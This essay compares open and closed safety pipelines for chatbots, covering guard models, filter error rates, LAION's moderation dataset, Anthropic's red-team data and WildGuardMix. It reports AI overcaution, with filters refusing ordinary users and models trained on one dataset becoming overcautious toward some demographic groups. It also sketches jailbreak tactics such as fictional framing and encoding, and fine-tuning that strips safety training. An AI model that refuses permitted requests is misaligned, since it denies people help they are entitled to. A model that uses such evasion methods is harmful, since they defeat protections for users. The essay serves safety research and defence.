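# Open-source and closed safety pipelines for language models, and the case for sharing safety tools

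## What a safety pipeline does, and which parts can be open

A safety pipeline is the training data, filters, written rules, tests and monitoring of live use that keep a chatbot's behaviour within limits. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing, including plenty that no company would want its product to repeat. Companies that sell chatbots have built most of their pipelines in private. A pipeline is a closed stack if its owner does not publish its data, detailed rules or weights (the trained numbers that determine what a model does). In 2023 LAION, a volunteer group that releases open datasets, argued that building pipelines in private slows progress on safety.

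### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a locked car without the key. Most people who ask this have locked their keys inside. A few want to steal a car, and nothing in the question distinguishes them from the rest.

Before any software runs, the company has to write a safety policy that defines which content counts as a violation. A plausible policy would permit the advice a roadside mechanic gives and forbid instructions for defeating a particular car model's immobiliser. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override, and defaults that they can. Policies also need testing, and *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, works with outside specialists to try its policies against difficult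 prompts. During the 2024 US election, one such exercise looked at when Claude might give out-of-date voting information. Anthropic responded by adding a banner that pointed users to an authoritative source, without changing the model.

An input filter then checks the message before the model starts to reply. Some filters are lists of banned terms, but many newer ones are guard models, which are separate models that label a prompt or a reply as harmful or harmless. A developer can run a guard model on its own machines or send each message to a moderation API, which is a guard model that its owner runs and that others can only query over the internet. Input filters often target jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model break its rules. The car thief might claim to be writing a heist film, or encode the question as letters and digits that a keyword list will miss.

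Filters often return a score instead of a decision, so the developer chooses what happens at each level. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a setup with two thresholds. The filter blocks prompts that score above the upper threshold. Prompts that score between the two reach the model, but the filter also checks the reply. Prompts below the lower threshold skip that second check, which saves money because most traffic looks harmless.

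A safety pipeline can also steer a model's reply instead of blocking it. When one of Anthropic's filters detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that guide Claude's reply. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from answering.

If the message passes, it reaches a model that has itself been trained to decline some requests. Developers do this largely through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. This layer can do the most with an ambiguous request, since the model can suggest a locksmith and say nothing about the immobiliser. But it is unreliable on its own. OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then do worse many messages later. OpenAI's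 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards and describes them as measuring one of several layers.

An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. It can catch problems that the input filter could not, such as a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question. In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes the same two checks around an image generator. A monitor examines all the text and images that go in, then examines the finished picture. Each check adds delay, which limits the size of a live filter. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in San Francisco, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) suggest that a developer might run a guard model with one billion parameters on live traffic and one with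 27 billion offline, where nobody is waiting for an answer.

After the model replies, the pipeline keeps a record of the exchange. Anthropic advises developers who build on Claude to store an ID with every call so that they can trace violating content afterwards. At OpenAI, automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff then read the flagged material in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Reviewers can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Logs also make it possible to spot patterns across messages. For example, forty questions from one account about forty models of locked car are more suspicious than a single question. Anthropic looks for such patterns by summarising individual interactions and then analysing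 the summaries.

Much of the safety work happens before release. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. Developers use the results to adjust the training, the filters and sometimes the product itself. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it concluded that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam. Before launch, Anthropic built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

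### Openness, part by part

A developer can publish any of these parts and keep the rest private, though the common labels don't make this clear. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, whether or not its training data is public. A tool is open-source if its code, and ideally its data and weights, are licensed for reuse and modification. François and colleagues compared 20 filters, counting each size of a model separately. Sixteen had downloadable weights, but the comparison lists published training data for only four of those.

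WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute Ai2, is one of the four. Llama Guard 3 is not one of them because Meta released only its weights. A developer can retrain the filter but cannot look up which training examples led it to flag a given sentence. Anthropic does not release even the weights of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it trains to guard its own models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 filtering systems, had to leave them out because no outside developer can install them.

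A developer can publish part of its written policy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced that the company was placing its main document on intended model behaviour in the public domain, along with prompts for testing whether models follow it. A year later the company cautioned that the document does not cover "every internal policy distinction". An outsider can therefore read the rule about dangerous instructions without learning exactly what the company allows in a hard case.

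Child protection has the clearest example of open and closed code that do the same job. Platforms find known abuse images by turning each picture into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and comparing it with a list of hashes of known material. The hashing tool PDQ is open-source, while developers need Microsoft's permission to use PhotoDNA. Neither tool will recognise a newly made image, because its hash isn't on the list.

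Withholding is easiest to justify for test sets. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, publishes 1,200 prompts from its AILuminate safety test and shares the full practice set of 12,000 on request. It keeps another 12,000 secret for official scoring, because a developer who had those prompts could train a model to pass them. MLCommons also keeps the official test's scoring model private, though its *Technical Users* page points developers to Llama Guard as an open substitute for practice runs. Gated access means releasing a dataset or model only to people who apply and accept conditions. Waibl and colleagues chose it for all four of their test sets, one of which contains harmful model replies.

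Incident records can also be open or closed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, offers its whole collection for download and added entries 1471 to 1618 between May and July 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026). California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets up a channel for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the digest at CalMatters. The statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts those reports from the state's public records law. The public may later get a partial view through a yearly report to the Legislature on reviewed incidents, starting on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

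The reasons for secrecy differ for each part of the pipeline. Publishing a test set makes it less useful as a test. Publishing a collection of harmful replies may help someone do harm, and publishing an incident report may expose a trade secret or an unfixed weakness. A good reason to hide one part, such as the test prompts, does not automatically justify hiding another, such as the policy.

Developers can also combine open and closed parts. They can put WildGuard, an open filter, in front of a closed model that they rent over the internet, or check the output of an open-weight model with the closed moderation API of Mistral, a French AI company. Closed pipelines can include outside tools too. OpenAI (2025) lists among its tools a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The practical difference between using open and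 closed models is who assembles the pipeline. Most closed models that developers reach over the internet come with some filtering, François and colleagues note. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has to find, connect and test any filters themselves, and can choose to leave them off.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Comparing an open filter with a closed one takes three numbers. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that a filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right:

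$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{harmful items flagged}}{\text{all harmful items}}$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless items flagged}}{\text{all harmless items}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{harmful items flagged}}{\text{all items flagged}}$$

The first two describe the filter on a given kind of traffic. Precision depends also on how rare harm is. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $p$ the share of all messages that are harmful, then

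$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If 1,000 of one million messages are harmful, a filter that detects 95% of harmful messages (realistic for a good current filter) flags 950 of them and misses 50. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless messages. The table shows the results for this rate and two lower ones.

| False-positive rate | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
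|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 0.3% | 950 | 2,997 | 24.1% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |

At a 2% false-positive rate, a human reviewer reads about 21 harmless messages for every harmful one. If the filter blocks automatically, nearly 20,000 people with ordinary questions get a refusal. Almost all of the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms, because a filter that caught all 1,000 harmful messages at the same false-positive rate would still have a precision under 5%.

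Harmful messages may be even rarer than one in a thousand. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier with 95% detection and a false-positive rate of 0.3% would have a precision of about 14% for the suicide-related messages and 3% for those suggesting psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

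A developer can usually trade one error for the other by changing the score at which the filter flags a message. Adding a second filter also shifts the balance. If either filter can block a message, each has the 95% and 2% rates above, and their errors are independent, together they catch 99.75% of harmful messages and wrongly block almost 4% of harmless ones. In practice, the same odd phrasing tends to get past both filters, so the real gain in detection is smaller.

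Filters also have a limit that engineering cannot remove. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for some policies, such as a ban on any program that would ever delete a user's files, because no general method can establish what an arbitrary program will eventually do. A filter that blocks everything forbidden under such a policy must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem does not predict how often a filter will err on ordinary traffic, so error rates still have to be measured.

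Openness starts to matter for these numbers when someone has to measure them. The input test set of Waibl and colleagues contains 300 harmless prompts, a reasonable size for a set that people check by hand, but a single false alarm on it is a rate of 0.33%. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts and one that wrongly flags 0.3% would usually each make at most one mistake on this set, although the first has twice the precision in live use. A company with millions of real messages can tell the two filters apart if someone labels enough of them, but outsiders mostly cannot. Some closed services also return a label without the underlying score, so outsiders cannot work out how the filter would behave at a different threshold.

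LAION's claim about secrecy therefore needs testing separately for each part of the pipeline, by asking three questions. Why did open safety tools lag behind closed ones, if much of the technique was public? What do people gain when a developer shares a dataset, a guard model or its code, and how much does the release help attackers? What can outsiders find and fix by inspecting a part directly, compared with only sending messages to a closed system and studying the replies?

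## LAION's 2023 moderation dataset and why open projects lacked safety tools

On 10 March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, LAION published the Open Instruction Generalist (OIG) dataset for training open alternatives to ChatGPT. *The OIG Dataset* (Nguyen, Suri et al., 2023) reports that it contains about 43 million instructions from 30 smaller datasets. Ontocord, a start-up that worked with LAION's volunteers, released a much smaller companion dataset, OIG-moderation, for training guard models. On the same day, Together (now Together AI), a company that hosts open models, published an open chatbot with a guard model trained on OIG-moderation.

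### What the release contained

Most of OIG-moderation came from data that other groups had already published. Its compilers reused Anthropic's red-team data, in which people try to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, and Ai2's ProsocialDialog, a collection of conversations in which the replies push back on problematic statements. They also turned entries from Civil Comments, a public archive of reader comments rated for toxicity, into instructions for a chatbot. LAION's members contributed prompts of their own. For the messages about depression, the compilers took a public dataset of words associated with depression, which were no longer in their original order, and used a volunteer's grammar-correcting model to turn them into sentences. These sentences may not read much like messages from a depressed person, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report checking whether they do.

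LAION lists two versions of the moderation dataset on its project page, one with about 66,000 items and one with 134,000. The larger version is about 0.3% of the size of the instruction dataset. Ontocord planned later versions in more languages, with example replies that would explain why a chatbot might decline to answer.

Together AI's *Announcing OpenChatKit* (2023) describes the chatbot that went with the dataset. The kit combined a 20-billion-parameter chat model, recipes for adapting it, a system for looking up documents and a six-billion-parameter guard model. The guard model sorts questions into five categories: casual, possibly needs caution, probably needs caution, needs caution, and needs intervention. The chatbot answers all questions except those in the last category. Even a mild complaint can be rated above casual. In the examples on the guard model's page, Together AI's *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B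 v1*, wanting to call in sick is casual, but hating your job and not wanting to go there "possibly needs caution".

The top step can cover people who need very different responses. Someone who describes suicidal thoughts may need intervention as much as someone planning an attack, and by default the kit would decline to answer either.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted each chatbot provider to set its own limits. A provider might, for example, permit sexual content but block prompts that try to extract personal information. It could also let users change some of these settings, as parental controls do. They reasoned that a system with millions of users should not impose the norms of one country or age group on everyone. They hoped filters would eventually accept or reject prompts based on locality and even the individual user, but warned that the first version might not do so.

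Together's guard model rates how serious a message is, regardless of its subject, so a request for erotica and a request for a stranger's address can get the same label. A provider that wanted to allow one and block the other could not do so with the model's five labels. The dataset as Nguyen and colleagues describe it also had labels by subject, such as hate and sexual content, which would have suited this purpose better. But Together had trained its model on the dataset's first version, which consisted of ProsocialDialog and some harmless questions from OIG.

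### The argument for sharing

The announcement argues for openness in only a few sentences. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that open safety pipelines did not exist on the same scale as those in ChatGPT and other commercial systems. They believed that keeping code, datasets and models private holds back progress on language model safety, and that sharing them lets users and researchers point out harms and suggest remedies. They also complained that, despite plenty of work on detecting toxic language, hardly anyone had documented how the methods performed inside a live chatbot. LAION and its partners wanted to test these methods in real products.

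ETCentric's *Researchers Developing Open-Source Challenger to ChatGPT* reports that Together's chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, made a similar argument to the press. He conceded that people can use AI maliciously, but said this is as true of closed systems as of open ones. He argued that society will find better solutions if more researchers can audit and improve the technology.

The gap in scale was probably real, though nobody outside OpenAI could measure it. Outsiders could see one part of OpenAI's pipeline, a moderation API released in August 2022 that checked text for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*, the API was free for developers who built on OpenAI's models. Developers who built on other models could use it only in a restricted trial, as Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Releases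 New & Improved GPT-Based Moderation Tools* explains. OpenAI also published its evaluation dataset and a paper on the method, but kept the trained classifier and its training data private. The method was public well before a comparable open tool existed. A volunteer with an open chatbot could read how a commercial filter worked and test a homemade one on the same examples, but would still have to find training data elsewhere.

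Nguyen and colleagues say in the announcement that they believe secrecy slows progress, but they name no project that it had delayed. Their dataset is better evidence, because they built it with little effort by reusing data that Anthropic, Ai2 and others had released. Otherwise, the volunteers would have had to write or collect tens of thousands of prompts themselves. This is a good reason to think that published safety data saves other people work, but it is much weaker evidence that any chatbot became safer.

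François and colleagues also draw an analogy to cybersecurity. They cite CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which describes a general consensus that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers often get the tools anyway. The analogy fits a filter's code fairly well, but is weaker for a collection of harmful prompts and replies, since an attacker may want the content itself.

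The announcement gave outsiders little information to help them find faults. It lists seven safety models trained on parts of the data but gives no error rate for any of them. Together tested its chat model on HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, but published no score for the guard model. The guard model's page warns of false positives and false negatives but gives no rate for either. Developers therefore had to label some data and run a test before they could estimate how many ordinary users the filter would turn away.

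The release is better read as a proposal with some early models than as a finished open pipeline. Nguyen and colleagues note under the list that the models were still in development and did not represent the final safety system for LAION's chatbots. Most of the seven were volunteers' experiments with small language models, and Together described its own, much larger model as a baseline for others to adapt.

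### What became of the project

Work on the guard model stopped almost immediately. The commit history of Together AI's *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B* (2023) shows that Together's staff last edited the model's page on 15 March 2023, five days after the launch, and that the only later entry came from a bot that added leaderboard scores. In June 2024, the second version of the dataset was still the latest on LAION's project page, and the multilingual edition had not appeared there.

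The projects around it wound down too. LAION had a larger sister project, Open Assistant, in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations to train an open chatbot. Willison (2023), in *4th November 2023*, reports that its founder announced the closure in October 2023. The founder pointed out that other teams were already training on the data, but said that the project could not justify the overhead of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. LAION has since added a notice to the documentation that Open Assistant has concluded. The code for Together's chatbot kit was last changed on 9 April 2024, and 91 issues were still open nearly two years later, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. Those issues concern the whole kit, not only the filter, but they suggest that the project had more trouble finding people to handle reports than people to file them.

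Together removed the guard model from its shared hosting service on 22 August 2024, according to Together AI's *Deprecations*. It removed dozens of other old models the same day, so this was probably routine cleanup. The removal did not affect the weights, which Together had published for download. The model's page at one point showed 1,095 downloads in a month, but download counts include automated traffic, so they are weak evidence that anybody relies on the model.

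*Legilimens* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 21,769 items from LAION's dataset to build and test a filter at Zhejiang University and to compare it with seven others. OpenAI's moderation API classified 65.85% of the test items correctly, Meta's Llama Guard 2 76% and GPT-4 79.35%. Outsiders had used shared safety data to examine a closed commercial filter, as LAION had predicted. The scores are harder to interpret, and that difficulty is one of the main reasons open tools lagged.

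### Why open tools lagged

The fullest account of why open projects lacked safety tools comes from the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which François and colleagues wrote and then updated in April 2025. Mozilla and Columbia University held the meeting in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, after six weeks of preparation, with more than 45 researchers and practitioners. The organisers had earlier gathered over 1,800 signatures for a letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. Because they were committed to it, their list of faults in open tools is more credible than their general claims for openness.

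They first point out that a company selling access to a closed model can build its filters once and apply them to every customer, whereas each developer who downloads an open-weight model has to start again. Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that promotes open AI, about the state of safety in 2024. The 110 respondents rated the importance of safety for their applications at about eight out of ten on average. Their top request was for better safety evaluations, followed by automated red-teaming and better filters. The survey is small, and people who answer questions about safety probably care about it more than most. But Spisak and colleagues also looked at what developers were releasing and concluded that safety had been "less of a focus" as open models multiplied.

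The open tools that did exist often overlapped and did not fit together. A comparison of 20 filters by François and colleagues shows some of the practical problems. Prompt Guard, Meta's detector for jailbreaks, reads up to 512 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), while Llama Guard 3 reads up to 128,000. A developer who wants to use both has to cut long messages into pieces for Prompt Guard and then combine the results. Some filters return a label, and others return text that the developer's code must interpret. Three of the 20 have licences that rule out commercial use. Only two give a reason for their decisions, so developers may be able to download a filter but not see why it blocked something. None of these problems is hard to solve in isolation, but each developer has to solve them again, and volunteers have had little money or recognition for building shared infrastructure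 that would spare them the work.

Differences in labelling were harder to resolve. A taxonomy is the list of categories that a dataset or filter uses, and almost every group had written its own. OIG-moderation's main scale has five levels of seriousness. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), a set of real messages to a chatbot, has a single yes-or-no label for toxicity. BeaverTails, another open dataset, sorts replies into 14 kinds of harm. To combine these, a developer must decide whether OIG-moderation's "probably needs caution" counts as toxic and which of the 14 kinds of harm it falls under. Often the only way to decide is to read the messages again.

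Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by counting "casual" as safe and "needs intervention" as unsafe, and dropping the three steps in between. Even then, the filters they compared were built for different tasks. OpenAI had built its API to find violations of its own content policy, and a message can need intervention without violating that policy. Wu and colleagues' own filter was right 94.67% of the time, but they had trained it on other items from the same dataset, so it had learned how the "needs intervention" label was applied there. Some of its 29-point lead over OpenAI's API must come from that advantage, but the published scores don't show how much.

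The alternative is to label everything again. For *AEGIS* (2024), a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA took prompts from Anthropic's public data, generated new replies with an open model and applied its own taxonomy. Twelve annotators made 86,736 judgements on 26,541 examples. At half a minute per judgement, that is more than 700 hours of work, not counting the two people who checked quality. A large company can easily pay for this, but most volunteer projects can't. The next group with a different policy may also have to relabel the data.

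Some methods of adapting a filter take less work. François and colleagues mention a Google framework that adapts a language model to a new policy with a few hundred labelled examples, and some open filters accept a description of new categories in the prompt. Developers at the convening wanted this kind of control, including adjustable thresholds and exceptions. LAION had proposed something close to this in 2023. But someone still has to test whether the adapted filter follows the new policy, and François and colleagues found little guidance on how to do that.

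Thirteen of the 20 filters worked only in English, only one accepted images, and none handled video. The datasets also favoured English, often by design. LMSYS, for example, removed all non-English messages before labelling *ToxicChat*. The dataset's four annotators looked only at the first exchange of each conversation, and a filter trained on such data may miss harm that builds up over several turns. François and colleagues note that developers sometimes train a filter on ordinary text, such as web comments, and then use it on conversations. Tools for child protection had further gaps because the law restricts who may hold the material needed to build and test them.

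Open-source tools were scarcest for monitoring models after release. For content safety, François and colleagues list eight tools for evaluating a model and only one for monitoring it in use, SynthID Text, which marks text as machine-generated. They note that it is not intended for production use. Openness by itself also helps least with monitoring, because a company that runs a chatbot can study its own logs, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model never sees the conversations people have with it. Shared code could help developers who have logs, but it doesn't give the others any conversations to monitor.

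LAION blamed secrecy, but much of this list has other causes. If OpenAI had published its whole pipeline in 2023, open developers would have gained a strong filter and a great deal of labelled data. The labels would still have followed OpenAI's policy, and someone would have had to map them onto other taxonomies, translate them and keep the filter up to date as new jailbreaks appeared. Secrecy best explains the shortage of realistic training data. Open projects could have lacked standards and upkeep no matter how much code was published.

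### What had changed by 2026

Safety labels have converged to some extent, though older datasets keep their original ones. According to Together AI's *Llama Guard 3 8B API*, Llama Guard 3 follows the hazard categories that MLCommons uses for its safety tests. VirtueGuard, a commercial filter in Together AI's model library, also uses the MLCommons taxonomy. A developer can now switch between an open filter and a commercial one and keep most of the same categories, although the filters may still differ in what they flag within a category.

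Open filters also cover more languages now. Llama Guard 3 already supported eight at the time of the convening, and newer ones such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard support many more.

Open training data is more plentiful, but the datasets overlap, so counting them exaggerates how much data there is. *ExpGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for specialised fields, started with 42,537 prompts from Anthropic's public data and 30,007 from Aegis 2.0, the successor to NVIDIA's dataset. Removing near-duplicates left 21,734 prompts from Aegis 2.0 and only 6,427 from Anthropic's data, about 15% of the original number. Part of the reason is that Aegis 2.0 contains prompts from Anthropic. Three years after OIG-moderation, new open datasets still drew on some of the same sources.

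Progress on monitoring is less clear. ROOST, which Columbia and Mozilla helped launch, set out to build open monitoring tools, including consoles where staff can review flagged material.

Upkeep remains a weak point even for filters backed by a large company. Between March 2025 and August 2026, Together AI removed five versions of Llama Guard from its shared hosting service, ending with Llama Guard 4 on 25 August 2026. Its current policy gives developers two or three weeks' notice of such removals. Anyone with the weights can keep running the filter, and a copy on a developer's own machines will not change without warning. But the developer then has to pay for the hardware and work out alone when the filter starts to miss new kinds of attack.

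## Anthropic's red-team data and WildGuardMix: publishing harmful prompts

The red-team data in LAION's moderation dataset came from conversations that Anthropic published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the conversations and why it released them.

### How Anthropic collected the attacks

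Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's experimental models. Anthropic asked them to "make the AI behave badly" and mostly let them choose how. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave each attack two chances to succeed. Anthropic also used these comparisons to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

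About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's data, and some of them reused a template, asking for an insult for one group after another. Raters also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Their agreement on a sample was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.49 when Anthropic reduced the ratings to yes or no. The published data also lack attacks that ask a model to play a malevolent character, although Anthropic's staff had found that these could produce harmful replies.

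Ganguli and colleagues set out their reasons for and against release in an appendix. They thought others could use the data to build safety classifiers and automate red-teaming, and they wanted to encourage a norm of sharing such findings. They also gave the cost of collecting the data as a reason to release it. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per conversation, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

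However, someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model or to find weaknesses in chatbots already in use. Readers might find the material upsetting, and some personal information might have survived the filtering. Anthropic could also get bad press if people quoted the worst replies. This commercial concern helps explain why so few companies publish such data. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that most organisations have strong incentives to keep their red-teaming results private.

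Anthropic's researchers consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, and concluded that releasing the red-team data would do more good than harm. But they recognized that they had made the decision "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such decisions. The dataset includes the harmlessness scores but not the model that produced them.

### What others built from the prompts

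Meta used the data for its first Llama Guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama Guard* that they kept only the first human message of each conversation. One of Meta's models then wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house red team labelled the resulting 13,997 prompts and replies. NVIDIA's team did much the same for AEGIS. Both companies wanted the human-written prompts because they are expensive to collect, while replies can be replaced cheaply.

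Other groups followed Anthropic's example and published their own data. *BeaverTails* (2023) credits Anthropic with sharing its red-team dataset and provides safety labels for over 330,000 question-and-answer pairs. Meta started with open data when it built its Llama Guard filter, but it published the filter's weights without the labelled examples.

### WildGuardMix

In June 2024, Ai2 released WildGuardMix, a dataset of 92,000 labelled examples, and WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter guard model trained on it. In the announcement, *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024), Nouha Dziri argued that economic and military pressure to advance AI would probably outpace work on safety. She presented the release as a hub where researchers and companies could work on safety together.

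WildGuardMix has labels for whether a prompt is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The refusal label is needed because a harmless reply isn't necessarily useful. If a programmer asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), the correct answer and a refusal are both harmless. A filter that detects only harm can't tell them apart, so it can't be used to measure how often a chatbot turns away ordinary users. The harmful examples cover 13 categories of risk under four headings: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

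Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, explain how they made the data:

- They generated plainly worded harmful requests, along with harmless requests that look similar or touch on sensitive subjects.
- They rewrote many of both kinds in the style of jailbreaks, using tactics found in two public collections of real chatbot conversations. Including harmless requests in disguise discourages the filter from treating every odd-looking prompt as an attack.
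- They had several language models write both a refusal and a compliant reply to many of the prompts.
- They used GPT-4 to check the labels and discard or relabel items that didn't match. In an audit of 500 items, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for harmful prompts, 82% for harmful replies and 95% for refusals.

About 87% of WildGuardMix's 86,759 training items are synthetic. Another 11% are annotator-written prompts from older datasets, including Anthropic's, and only 2% are prompts from real users, labeled by OpenAI's moderation API. The dataset is open but depends heavily on two closed tools, GPT-4 and the moderation API, and any systematic error in how GPT-4 classifies harm could have passed into the filter.

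Rao and colleagues also measured what each ingredient contributed by retraining WildGuard without it. They report F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate and is high only if both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

Removing the older annotator-written prompts lowered the average F1 for harmful replies on public tests from 82.4% to 76.4%, but lowered it by less than a point on Ai2's own test. Removing the real users' prompts lowered F1 on the real messages in ToxicChat by 10.3 points. These results are the most direct evidence here that published data improves later filters. They also show that a small amount of realistic data can make a large difference.

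### How good WildGuard was, and what has overtaken it

When it was released, WildGuard was the best open filter on most tests and performed about as well as GPT-4. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. "Best other open filter" is the highest-scoring open filter in each row, excluding WildGuard. WildGuardTest is the human-labelled test set that Ai2 released with the training data.

| Task | WildGuard | Best other open filter | GPT-4 |
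|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, public tests | 86.1 | 80.0 | 84.6 |
| Harmful prompts, WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 78.5 | 87.9 |
| Harmful replies, public tests | 82.4 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| Harmful replies, WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| Refusals, WildGuardTest | 88.6 | 73.1 | 92.4 |

Rao and colleagues also tested WildGuard as a filter for an open chatbot, using 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 79.8% with no filter to 2.4% with WildGuard, compared with 53.1% with Llama Guard 2. WildGuard caused refusals on only 0.4% of harmless prompts. But Ai2 had produced these test prompts with the same jailbreak method it used for WildGuard's training data, so the results probably overstate how well WildGuard works.

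Newer filters have outscored WildGuard. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's largest Qwen3Guard model averages 90.0% on seven English tests of harmful prompts, against 85.8% for WildGuard. Qwen3Guard can label a message "controversial", and the developer chooses whether to count that label as harmful. The 90.0% figure uses whichever setting did better on each test. With one setting throughout, the average is about 86%, barely ahead of WildGuard.

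Qwen3Guard has the clearer advantages of covering 119 languages and dialects and coming in a version small enough to run on modest hardware. Alibaba trained it on over 1.19 million examples, nearly 14 times as many as WildGuard had. Alibaba released the models and one test set but not the training data, so WildGuardMix remains useful to anyone who wants to see what a strong filter was trained on.

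### What outsiders found in the labels

LAION had predicted that sharing would let outsiders point out faults. The best example concerns Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a companion to the red-team conversations that developers use to train chatbots. For each pair of replies in its "harmless" part, crowdworkers picked the more harmful one, and the other became the preferred reply.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, labelled about 4,200 of the preferred conversations by hand. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the chatbot declined or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were preferred because the alternative was worse. By then, developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models.

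They also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the data than in the helpful part. Small models they trained on the data became overcautious to different degrees for different demographic groups. Researchers could not have traced this behaviour to its source by messaging a finished chatbot.

Publishing the red-team conversations made it possible to correct their faults, but no one was responsible for doing so. Anthropic states in its datasheet that it hosts the data but does not maintain them, and it planned no updates. Developers who read the audit can filter the data themselves, but the audit came about two years after the release, when many models had already been trained on the data.

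Smaller developers have the most to gain from published data. A start-up is unlikely to spend the $600,000 or more that Anthropic's collection cost, but it can train a filter of WildGuard's size if someone else supplies the data. Rao and colleagues also object that commercial moderation services change over time, which makes results hard to reproduce.

### Whether the data helps attackers

A developer with bad intentions can use data meant for training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests to train it to comply instead. If each pair in the data has a better and a worse reply, the developer can train the chatbot to prefer the worse one. Ganguli and colleagues put this first among the risks.

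Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that developers should keep safety data confidential, because an attacker who has it could choose the most damaging material for fine-tuning. They trained copies of a model on different safety examples, then fine-tuned the copies for other purposes. A copy's safety training tended to wear off more when the later data resembled its safety examples, with a difference of up to about ten percentage points in the rate of harmful replies.

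The experiment is better evidence for the link with similarity than for the conclusion about secrecy. Hsiung and colleagues did not compare attackers who had the safety data with attackers who didn't. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful material, without added defences, also undid most of the safety training in every copy, whatever safety examples it had started with. Keeping the safety data secret might therefore help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models on its own servers and can screen what they upload, but it offers little protection for an open-weight model, which users can train on anything.

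Attackers can also get harmful text elsewhere. Ganguli and colleagues cite GPT-4chan as a warning about public data, but the independent researcher who made it in 2022 didn't need a safety dataset. He trained it on posts from a notoriously offensive forum. Red-team data probably adds little to what a determined person can already get, as long as the replies contain nothing dangerous.

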